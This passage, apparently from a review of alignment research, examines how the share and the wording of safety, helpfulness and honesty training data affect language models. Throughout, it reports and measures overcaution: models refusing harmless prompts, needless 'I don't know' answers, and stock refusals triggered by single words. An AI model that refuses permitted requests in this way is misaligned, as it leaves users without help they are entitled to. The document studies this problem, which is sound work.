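Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model first identifies the kind of conversation, then scores the answers by the matching standard. Larger models would be better at the first step. If a model could separate the datasets perfectly and had enough capacity to learn both, their relative weighting should not matter.

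The data may have made that first step too easy. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited HH-RLHF, the public release of these comparisons. The helpfulness conversations were about things like cooking, history and holidays, and the harmlessness conversations were about things like digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. The two parts shared only one topic, small talk between the crowdworker and the assistant. A preference model could therefore do well on both test sets by recognising the topic, so its accuracy would reveal little about how it treats an innocent question about alcohol.

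Keeping the total fixed also means that every added harmlessness comparison displaces a helpfulness one. Bai and colleagues fitted a rough formula to models trained only on helpfulness, which helps to estimate the effect. If its logarithms are natural ones, then for a model of fixed size, going from $D_1$ to $D_2$ comparisons changes accuracy by about

$$0.015\,\ln\frac{D_2}{D_1}$$

Halving the data from 42,000 to 21,000 comparisons therefore lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, and cutting it to 4,200 lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points. Missing examples could account for some of the slope near the ends of the curves, but not for accuracy below chance.

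Mixing preference data does not always create a conflict between tasks. When Bai and colleagues combined their data with comparisons of article summaries, large preference models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone.

### Multiplying the harmlessness loss

In a companion test, Bai and colleagues changed an objective weight instead of the mixture. They had more helpfulness data than harmlessness data, so they multiplied the harmlessness loss by a factor $\lambda$ of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10:

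$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. Elsewhere, the paper describes these figures as increases in the error rate, so they are presumably percentage points.

Average accuracy over the two goals was higher with $\lambda$ at 2 or 3 than at 1. If this test used the first two batches of data, as most of the paper's experiments did, harmlessness had 31% of the total weight at $\lambda=1$, 48% at $\lambda=2$, 58% at $\lambda=3$ and 82% at $\lambda=10$. In that case, the best settings weighted the two goals almost equally, which is also roughly where the small models peaked in the mixture sweep.

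The measure favours an even balance, which makes that result less interesting. Averaging the two accuracies gives a mistake on a harmlessness pair the same weight as one on a helpfulness pair. A developer who receives one harmful request in a thousand, or who considers one harmful answer worse than a hundred needless refusals, would want to weight the two accuracies differently and might then choose a different balance.

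### Over-caution in the finished assistant

Bai and colleagues used their preference models, which score answers, to train language models by reinforcement learning. Many of the early language models were too cautious to be very useful. They gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

To find the cause, the researchers tracked how the preference model scored a 52-billion-parameter language model's answers during training, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They compared these scores with those of the answers in the human-labelled data. On harmlessness prompts, the language model's scores had risen to the upper tail of the scores in that data, while on helpfulness prompts they were still in the ordinary range. The researchers concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness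 and not far enough on helpfulness.

They think this happened because harmlessness is easier to learn. To score very well on a harmful request, a model only has to recognise it and reply with something like "I can't answer that." Helpfulness has no comparable shortcut, since writing a good email takes different skills from debugging a program.

They responded by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, which changes the mixture of prompts but not the preference model. They describe the problem as only partly solved and do not give the share they settled on. In their final training runs, they also checked how often the language model itself gave the better answer in a held-out pair the higher probability. This did not improve on harmlessness pairs during training, and they suspect the large share of helpfulness prompts was the cause.

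Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, later varied the share of safety prompts in reinforcement learning at OpenAI. More safety prompts made the model safer and slightly more prone to over-refusal, an effect in the same direction as Anthropic had seen.

The mixture sweep could not have predicted any of this, because a preference model's accuracy depends on choosing between two existing answers, whereas reinforcement learning searches for whatever answer scores highest. A bland refusal may be the right choice when the test set pairs it with a harmful answer, but still be a poor answer to give repeatedly. Higher scores also did not translate fully into better conversations, as the preference model overestimated how much crowdworkers would prefer the later versions of the assistant.

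The final models trained on both goals were very helpful, and much less harmful than those trained on helpfulness alone. But when crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred the helpfulness-only models.

The sweep also covered only two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. Honesty entered only through the helpfulness labels, so the experiment can't show how a separate honesty dataset would change the best proportions. Bai and colleagues expected other techniques to work better for honesty.

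### What the labels left out

A better mixing ratio would not have fixed the harmlessness data. Crowdworkers continued each conversation from the more harmful answer, which let them explore how badly the model could behave, so the conversations got worse as they went on. Reversing the labels afterwards only identifies the less harmful answer in each pair, which may still be bad.

Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. Beyond the first turn, however, their data never showed what such a reply looks like. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because if a flat refusal already counts as the least harmful answer, the model has nothing further to learn. Bai and colleagues advise others to have crowdworkers choose the best answer instead. This can be difficult, since in early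 trials some workers were confused by having to provoke the model while also choosing its least harmful reply, and made errors.

Chehbouni and colleagues measured how bad the data is. They read about 4,200 of the answers that the dataset treats as the harmless choice and sorted them into three groups:

| Kind of answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
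| Unhelpful: nonsense, a misunderstanding, or a repetition of the request | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

They did the sorting themselves, and other readers might draw the lines elsewhere. But even if the acceptable share doubled, it would still be under a quarter. If 30% of a mixture were harmlessness data from this source, only about 3.5% of all pairs would have an acceptable reply to a harmful request as the preferred answer. Raising the harmlessness weight would mostly teach the model to favour incompetent answers over harmful ones, and harmful answers over worse ones.

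The audit also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness conversations, while "American" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness ones. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the data with DPO. They chose models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute any caution to this dataset, and found that over-refusal can differ between demographic groups. Changing the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness data would change how much a model refuses overall, but the data would still associate certain groups with harmful requests.

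Mu and colleagues see a similar problem in vague instructions, which leave labellers to rely on their own biases and can make a model overcautious. In one experiment on questions about self-harm, some labellers favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. They instead wrote rules for a good refusal, such as that it should apologise briefly and not judge the user. A language model graded answers against these rules, and the researchers added the result to the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness. They also included borderline requests that the model should answer.

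On a score that combines safety with usefulness, this method reached 97.1, a model trained for helpfulness alone reached 95.8, and a model trained with human safety labels reached 91.7. The comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the labels, because the rules and the labels also entered training in different ways. Still, it suggests that over-caution doesn't depend only on the proportions of the training data.

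### Later experiments

Later researchers have mostly compared a few mixtures, or compared training on one goal with training on both, rather than repeating the whole sweep. The study closest to the original is Tanwar and Atanasova's *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026). They trained 54 preference models on HH-RLHF, using three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, three random seeds, and either the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data or both. The table gives the average share of pairs that the models ranked correctly on four tests, where guessing would again give 50%.

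| Test | Helpfulness data only | Harmlessness data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests (AlpacaEval, hard pairs) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| Dangerous requests, where a refusal is better | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts, where a refusal is better | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts, where an answer is better | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

The single-goal models also did far worse than chance on the other goal in test sets that other researchers had built. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in finished language models. When they trained a model on HH-RLHF prompts with a reward for helpfulness alone, its share of harmless answers fell from 75% to 51%. Training with a reward for safety alone raised that share to almost 100% but lowered the helpfulness score from 5.75 to −2.53.

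The models trained on both kinds of data kept most of their helpfulness but lost a good deal of their harmlessness, and on dangerous requests they too scored below chance. Pooled HH-RLHF contains far more helpfulness data, which may explain this difference, but Tanwar and Atanasova did not vary the ratio. The mixed models trained on everything that both kinds of specialist had seen, so missing examples cannot explain why they did worse, a possibility the original left open.

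Mixing reduced accuracy less in larger SmolLM2 models. On held-out HH-RLHF data, the mixed model was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the average of the two specialists at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. Among GPT-2 models, the largest lost about 6 points, more than the two smaller ones, but its results also varied far more between runs.

Tanwar and Atanasova's inference that harmlessness training makes a model more robust is doubtful. On a test with misleading answers that only look helpful, the harmlessness-trained models were right 74% of the time and the helpfulness-trained ones 23%. These figures add up to nearly 100%, and the same result would appear if harmlessness training had simply taught the models to rate helpful-looking answers lower, as they plainly do on ordinary requests.

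Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the conflict by identifying the neurons (individual units of the network) most active on each goal's data. About half were common to both goals, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in a mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off neurons specific to one goal lowered accuracy by little more than a point at most.

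They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. Activity from the two specialists tended to push the mixed model's accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tests, but hardly did so on helpfulness tests. This somewhat supports the view that the goals compete for limited capacity, though only in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) varies the share of a third kind of preference data, which rewards protecting private information. As that share rose, harmlessness accuracy fell steadily in a model with 270 million parameters but not in one with 2 billion. Helpfulness stayed broadly stable in both. This fits the pattern that changing the mixture harms larger models less, but the two models came from different generations and may have differed in numerical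 precision, so size may not be the reason.

Evidence about finished models is less reassuring. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used DPO to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to carry out tasks with simulated tools. Safety here meant avoiding risky actions, such as deleting important files when a user asks for more disk space. Plaut trained the models on safety alone, helpfulness alone, one after the other, or the average of the two scores. The results fell roughly along a single line, with safer models being less helpful ($R^2=0.77$), and training on the average only produced another point on that line.

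Surprisingly, the training data did not contain this trade-off. Safety and helpfulness scores in the data were almost uncorrelated ($R^2=0.01$), and some examples scored well on both, typically by gathering information and then offering the user clear options. The models did not learn that strategy. The order of training also mattered. When safety training came first, the models kept 84% of the resulting safety gain after later helpfulness training. A developer who trains in several stages therefore can't predict the outcome from the overall data proportions.

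Ratios can still matter a great deal at this size. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and safety preferences from SafeRLHF, and compares standard training with a version that weights the two datasets equally. Equal weights raised the AlpacaEval score from 6.9% to 15.5%, while the ToxiGen safety score stayed above 99.9% with both. Standard training left the model less helpful on AlpacaEval than it was before preference training, when it scored 8.6%. The extra weight on safety gained nothing because safety had reached its ceiling, much as Bai and colleagues found with their over-cautious assistant. IFEval would hardly have revealed the problem, since the two models' scores differed by only three points.

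*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) tests one part honesty and harmlessness data to 5, 10 or 20 parts helpfulness data. One to ten usually gave the best average score, so an equal split is not a general rule either. Those experiments started from Llama 3 and Mistral models that their developers had already trained as assistants, whereas Bai and colleagues had to teach their preference models from scratch how to score refusals.

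## How much safety data to add to instruction tuning

For instruction tuning, the simplest experiment is to keep the task data fixed, vary the number of safety examples, and measure harm and over-refusal at each amount. Several groups have run versions of this experiment, and the mixtures they chose range from about 1% safety data to about half.

### The early dose experiments

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on this question. It added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of machine-written instructions and answers. The safety examples began as questions that people had used to provoke a model into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe answers, mostly refusals. The table shows the helpfulness scores of LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, for each number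 of safety examples added.

| Safety examples added | Share of the mixture | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 31.2% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 31.8% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 30.8% |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 33.5% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 33.0% |

Without safety data, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harm began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Adding more examples also increased over-refusal. With 2,000, the model refused more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns for harm.

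The AlpacaEval scores do not reflect this downside, because they differ only within the noise. A developer who measured only harm and general helpfulness would have concluded that 2,000 examples were at least as good as 500.

The often repeated figure of 3% comes from this paper's abstract. Three per cent of 20,000 general examples is 600, which falls between two of the amounts of safety data that Bianchi and colleagues tested. Most of the drop in harmful responses had happened by about that point, but they did not test whether the same percentage would work with 2,000 general examples or 200,000.

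In Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, the wording of the safety examples mattered as well as their number. Models trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The general data can also contain uncounted safety examples. Guanaco, a model fine-tuned on a public collection of assistant conversations, gave 24 unsafe answers out of 50, compared with 44 for the Alpaca-trained model. Bianchi and colleagues inferred that the collection already included some refusals, so two studies that add no safety data can still train on different amounts of it.

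Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes a similar test in the reinforcement learning stage. The developers kept the helpfulness data fixed and increased the share of their available safety data that they used from 0% to 100%. Average helpfulness scores stayed flat, but the model wrongly refused more borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are not. It is encouraging that this agrees with the LLaMA results, though a percentage of safety data in reinforcement learning does not translate into a percentage of example answers in instruction tuning. Both experiments also kept plenty of general or helpfulness data in the mixture throughout.

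### When refusals crowd out general data

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report that Manacá, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, refused only about 1 to 3% of harmful requests after instruction tuning on 291,223 examples. They tried to fix this with DPO but failed, as two attempts had on the previous generation of Manacá. In one of those earlier attempts, the model learned to rank the training pairs almost perfectly but still refused none of 16 new harmful prompts.

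The researchers ran a second, much smaller round of instruction tuning that combined refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and general examples. To make the model safer, they increased the harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 refusals, but kept the general examples at 200. General data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%.

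Raising the general examples to 1,700 restored their earlier share of the data and cut over-refusal to 23.5%. The model still refused some requests it clearly should have answered, such as requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis. Menezes and colleagues then increased the helpful answers from 145 to 280, repeating good examples about crises, and over-refusal fell to 11.8%. The share of general data hardly changed in this step, so the improvement probably came from the added answers.

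After this trial and error, they ran a controlled scan in which they kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and varied only the amount of general data. The table converts their percentages into numbers of test prompts and adds the share of refusals in each mix.

| General data | Refusals | Harmful prompts refused, of 16 | Harmless prompts refused, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 | 11 |
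| 20% | 68% | 16 | between 5 and 11 |
| 30% | 59% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 | 4 |

The drop from 11 wrongful refusals to 2 is large enough to take seriously, but the rise at 60% is not, because it is a difference of two prompts and the researchers trained only one model per mix. They recommend 40% general data but accept that their test sets can't distinguish between 30%, 40% and 50%. On larger test sets, their final model, trained with 48.3% general data, refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 14.3%). This confirms that the chosen mix works, but not that it works better than similar mixes.

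Adding more ordinary answers to the same set of refusals made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests. Over-refusal therefore depends on the share of refusals in the training data, at least for a small model in a short second round of training.

### How the refusals are worded

A typical safety example combines a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that") with an explanation of what is wrong with the request. To study these parts separately, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 harmful prompts from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and prepared three sets of answers, containing the stock refusal alone, the explanation alone, or both. They added 1,024 Alpaca examples and fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had not been instruction-tuned before.

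They then repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples. The table shows the share of safe XSTest prompts that each model answered properly after training with 256 safety examples and with 2,048.

| Model | Refusal only | Refusal and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.16 | 0.39 → 0.35 | 0.71 → 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.56 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
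| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 → 0.20 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.65 → 0.54 |

The Llama results are the most striking. When the safety data used bare refusals as answers, compliance with safe prompts fell at every step, to 0.32 at 512 examples, 0.24 at 1,024 and 0.16 at 2,048. With explanations alone, it stayed near 0.7. The harmful prompts were the same in both cases, so whether a developer concluded that extra safety data does serious harm to compliance or hardly any would depend on which set of answers they used.

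Explanations alone gave much higher compliance than bare refusals in all four models, but they did not always slow the fall in compliance as safety data was added. Qwen lost 11 percentage points with either, and Gemma lost 10 with bare refusals and 8 with explanations. The wording of refusals therefore affects how often a model over-refuses more reliably than it affects how quickly over-refusal grows with more safety data.

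Adding more than 256 safety examples did not make any of the models much safer, because with 256 examples every model already complied with at most 6% of the prompts in two sets of harmful requests.

Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening encourages the model to react to individual words. Since "I'm sorry" begins every answer to a harmful prompt, the model can produce the right opening from words like "kill" or "shoot" alone, without identifying what the user wants. They tested this by putting "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusing, in front of the explanations. The Llama model's compliance with safe prompts still fell from 0.71 to 0.44. Repetition seems to cause much of the drop, since rotating 15 different refusals, each followed by an explanation, gave 0.55, compared with 0.39 for a single stock refusal.

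In another test, they added the stock refusal only to answers to prompts containing a particular word. When the word was "steal", the Llama model's compliance with harmless prompts about stealing fell from 0.64 to 0.52, and the drops for "drug" and "shoot" were similar. The evidence for "money" is weaker than the paper suggests. Compliance with prompts about money fell from 0.60 to 0.36, but it also fell to 0.42 when they attached the refusals to any of the other four words.

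Compliance on safe prompts also depended on the content of the explanations. For the Llama model, it was 0.80 with explanations that named the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") and 0.66 with explanations that referred only to "this kind of behavior". Keeping only the first sentence of each explanation worked about as well, so length does not account for the advantage of explanations.

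Training on explanations alone left the Llama model slightly less safe on one set of malicious requests. It complied with 6% of them, compared with 2% after training on refusals with explanations. The two versions did about equally well on four collections that include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

### Which safety examples go in

The choice of harmful prompts and the quality of their answers can matter even more than the wording. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study safety-trained models that lose some of their safety when a user fine-tunes them for a narrow task, such as school mathematics or translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples and varied only the source of the safety examples. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer, averaged across seven tasks.

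| Safety data (about 1%) | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, random examples | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, longest answers | 53.7% | 57.3% | 83.1% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| BeaverTails, random examples | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

A random 1% from Aegis, a public safety dataset, made all three models safer, but a random 1% from BeaverTails, another public safety dataset, made them less safe than no safety data. Even within Aegis, the Llama model's share of unsafe answers ranged from 4.3% to 53.7% depending on which examples the researchers picked.

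Safety datasets can contain unsafe answers. One low-ranked example asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe answer starts to explain the easiest way. Increasing the share of such data teaches the model to comply with harmful requests. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data for models fine-tuned on mathematics, more BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data made them much safer, but adding more sometimes reversed part of the gain. The researchers suspect that the models had overfitted to the few kinds of risk in the sample. When safety improved, over-refusal on XSTest generally rose.

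DataRx, their selection method, looks for examples that teach the model something it does not already do. It first records the model's internal activity on 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers and averages each group. Any prompt and answer can then receive a refusal score $R$, which is higher the closer its internal activity lies to the average refusal and the further from the average harmful answer. The value of a safety example with prompt $x$ is

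$$R(x,\,y_{\text{safe}})-R(x,\,y_{\text{own}})$$

where $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the answer in the dataset and $y_{\text{own}}$ is the answer the model gives before fine-tuning. For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer, which contained harmful suggestions, scored −0.10, so the example is worth 0.24. For a question about robbing the Louvre, the model already refused more firmly than the dataset did, and the value is −0.02.

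A simpler test supports the idea. The researchers divided harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered, then paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the prompts the model had answered made all three models safer than training on those it had refused. Because the refusals were identical, the difference must come from the prompts.

The table still overstates the benefit of the scoring method, because DataRx considers only examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal, while the random samples have no such filter. A rival method that applies a similar filter and then samples evenly across types of harm reduced the Llama model's unsafe answers on BeaverTails from 59.2% to 27.9%. Removing the bad examples and covering a range of harms is therefore enough to achieve roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

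Careful selection also helps models with no earlier safety training. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They looked for features that appear more often in harmful prompts than in general ones, such as those for financial fraud or biological weapons. They picked 1,200 prompts one at a time, always taking the prompt that added the most new safety features per word. On jailbreaks from SALAD-Bench, the model trained on these prompts gave unsafe answers 10.0% of the time, compared with 19.7% for a model trained on 1,200 random examples from the same source.

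### Harmless prompts that look harmful

If a model confuses harmless requests with harmful ones, adding examples of the harmless kind to its training data should help. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their models over-refused partly because the training data had too few prompts like those in XSTest. Several datasets now supply such prompts. FalseReject has a training set of about 15,000 difficult prompts in 44 categories, and EvoRefuse-Align has about 3,000. Neither includes ordinary safety data. WildJailbreak, with 262,000 examples, combines harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes.

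Li and colleagues built a much smaller combination, Less is Safer, with 1,200 examples of each kind. For the harmless half, they used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to rewrite OR-Bench prompts to sound more dangerous, until a separate safety filter flagged them but Gemini still classified them as harmless. They also used Gemini to write the answers, which help with the harmless part of the request and warn about any risk. They compared this dataset with 2,400 examples of either kind alone, using a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had already fine-tuned on Alpaca. The averages below cover four safety benchmarks and five over-refusal benchmarks.

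| Training examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 harmful prompts | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 2,400 harmless lookalikes | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| 1,200 of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Replacing half of the harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes halved over-refusal but raised the rate of unsafe answers by 2.3 percentage points. Using only lookalikes left the model far less safe, so a developer who adopts a dataset like FalseReject still needs safety data.

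The researchers chose the numbers of harmful prompts and lookalikes by a search on validation data. With harmful prompts alone, raising the number from 600 to 1,000 cut unsafe answers from 2.75% to 1.00%, but raising it to 1,800 cut them only to 0.70%. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0% throughout. They then added lookalikes to 1,200 harmful prompts. Over-refusal fell from 12.0% with no lookalikes to 4.0% with 600 and 1.4% with 1,200, while unsafe answers rose slightly, from 0.85% to 1.10%.

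The final mixture used equal numbers of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, but the search does not show that this ratio is best. Using 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,400 lookalikes gave 1.50% unsafe answers and 1.0% over-refusal, which is not clearly a worse compromise. On a validation set of 500 prompts, the gap between 1.0% and 1.4% over-refusal is two prompts.

The flat over-refusal curve also needs careful interpretation because it seems to contradict the LLaMA experiments. The validation prompts came from the same source and rewriting process as the training lookalikes. On the five outside benchmarks, the model trained on 2,400 harmful prompts over-refused more than half the time, far above the 12% in validation. The search also used a lower learning rate than the final comparison. A developer who relied on the validation results alone to choose the amount of safety data would have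 badly underestimated over-refusal.

Adding much more safety data can bring little improvement. Training the Llama model on all 19,000 examples of TRIDENT-Edge, a dataset of harmful prompts, instead of a random 2,400 reduced unsafe answers from 2.3% to 2.0% and over-refusal from 52% to 49%. The gains were larger with WildJailbreak, which contains both harmful and benign prompts. Going from 2,400 examples to all 262,000 reduced unsafe answers from 18% to 11% and over-refusal from 37% to 29%. More data of both kinds can therefore help with both problems, but these gains took over 100 times as much data.

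Which dataset leads to fewer refusals of harmless prompts depends on the benchmark. The Llama model trained on Less is Safer refused 34.8% of safe XSTest prompts and 10.5% of FalseReject prompts, while the one trained on all of WildJailbreak refused 6.4% and 48.7%. Less is Safer may owe part of its advantage on FalseReject to its lookalikes, which were produced with a method inspired by FalseReject. Training on lookalikes evidently helps a model more with prompts in the same style than with harmless prompts in general.

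### Whether any percentage holds

The following table compares some of these mixtures. The shares refer to the training stage that contained the safety data, and the over-refusal figures from Li and colleagues and from Kim and Kim are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Study | Safety examples | Share | Harmless prompts over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,000 | 9% | More than 50% (XSTest) |
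| Kim and Kim, refusal and explanation | 256 | 20% | 61% (XSTest) |
| Kim and Kim, explanation only | 256 | 20% | 29% (XSTest) |
| Menezes and colleagues | 1,539 | 44% | 9% (Portuguese prompts) |
| Li and colleagues | 1,200 | 50% | 35% (XSTest) |

Small differences here aren't meaningful, because the models, test prompts and judges all differ. Kim and Kim, for instance, count an answer as a refusal if it contains any disclaimer. But the mixtures with 44% and 50% safety data look better than the one with 9%, which suggests that no particular percentage marks the point where safety data becomes excessive. The 44% and 50% mixtures also include examples of harmless requests that the model should answer, while the 9% mixture has none beyond its ordinary Alpaca data.

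It is unclear which training examples to count when calculating the percentage of safety data. Refusals make up 44% of the examples in Manacá's second round of instruction tuning, but 0.5% of all its instruction-tuning examples. For the Llama model trained on Less is Safer, harmful prompts make up 50% of the last stage, but about 2% when the earlier Alpaca training is included. Someone could therefore cite either model as evidence for a very large or very small share of safety data.

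Neither 3% nor 10% is a reliable share of safety data across studies. The 3% figure comes from an experiment that added one dataset of refusals to 20,000 Alpaca examples, where 10% (2,000 examples) was already too much. At 1%, safety data made models much safer or much less safe, depending on its source. The right share may also depend on model size, since Llama 3's developers used a larger share of safety data for their smaller model.

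The number of examples needed to reduce harm is somewhat more consistent. Bianchi and colleagues saw most of the benefit by 500 to 1,000 examples, Li and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 1,000, and Kim and Kim needed no more than 256. These studies all tested direct harmful requests on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and resisting jailbreaks may require more examples. A few hundred checked and varied examples are therefore a reasonable starting point. There is no comparable number for over-refusal. If it rises, a developer can add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, rewrite stock refusals as specific explanations, or restore general examples that the refusals have crowded out, all of which are better than simply removing safety data.

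## Adding honesty data

Researchers have tried two kinds of honesty data: *abstention data*, which pairs questions with some version of "I don't know", and preference data scored for honesty or truthfulness.

### Building a set of "I don't know" examples

Developers have to test their own model before they can write abstention data for it, because a quiz question that one model can't answer may be easy for another. A request for a bomb recipe, by contrast, is harmful whichever model receives it.

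Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, built honesty training data from TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions with known answers. They had Llama 2 Chat 13B answer each question ten times. If at least one answer was right, they counted the question as known and trained the model on one of its correct answers. Otherwise they trained it on a fixed apology for being unable to answer. The training set had 8,000 questions, and the model could not be expected to know the answers to about a quarter of them.

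The table shows how often the trained models declined questions they could not answer (correct refusals) and questions the original model had answered correctly (needless refusals).

| Method | Correct refusals | Needless refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No honesty training | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| One training answer per question | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
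| The same, with confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| All ten sampled answers, wrong ones replaced | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The last method produces more abstentions from the same questions. If the model gets a question right three times in ten, this method trains on three answers and seven apologies, while the basic method trains on one answer and no apology. The larger share of apologies may explain part of the rise in both kinds of refusal. Raising the accuracy threshold for counting a question as known also increased both kinds.

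Training on abstentions did little harm on other tasks. With the last method, the average helpfulness rating GPT-4 gave the model on tasks such as writing and coding fell from 8.62 to 8.56 out of 10, and safety hardly changed. But abstaining transferred poorly to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where the model declined only 9.5% of the questions it could not answer. A few per cent of the training questions can evidently change behaviour a great deal on questions in the same format. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 raised that 9.5% to 79%, but needless refusals rose from 4% to 45% and accuracy fell from 50% to 34%.

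### The share of "I don't know" answers

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the ratio most directly in *Delusions of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions each, and varied the share with "I don't know" as the target answer from 10% to 90%. They chose the questions for that share from those the model had answered wrongly.

They report how often each model then declined questions it used to get wrong, and how often it declined questions overall. Multiplying the first rate by the model's original error rate and subtracting the result from the second gives an estimate of needless refusals. In the table, "errors" are questions the model used to get wrong, and "others" are the rest, nearly all of which it used to get right.

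| "I don't know" share | Llama 3.1 8B: errors / others declined | Qwen2.5 7B: errors / others declined | Mistral 7B: errors / others declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% / 8% | 43% / 8% | 35% / 18% |
| 30% | 75% / 28% | 70% / 19% | 71% / 53% |
| 50% | 87% / 45% | 86% / 36% | 87% / 74% |
| 70% | 94% / 67% | 93% / 52% | 93% / 86% |
| 90% | 98% / 91% | 98% / 81% | 98% / 95% |

These estimates are rough because they depend on how the researchers divided errors into confident and less confident ones, and a different division could shift them by several points. The models differ by more than that. At any given share, all three declined to answer a similar proportion of the questions they had previously got wrong, but at 30% Qwen also declined about a fifth of the other questions and Mistral more than half. A share that suits one model can therefore be far too high for another of about the same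 size.

The returns also diminish quickly. Out of 100 questions, the Llama model originally got 69 right and 29 wrong. If training changed only which questions it declined, it would get about 66 right and 18 wrong at a 10% share, 52 right and 7 wrong at 30%, and 39 right and 4 wrong at 50%. Going from 10% to 30% loses about 14 right answers to avoid 11 wrong ones. Going from 30% to 50% loses a dozen more right answers to avoid only three or four wrong ones, which makes sense only if a wrong answer is several times worse than a needless refusal.

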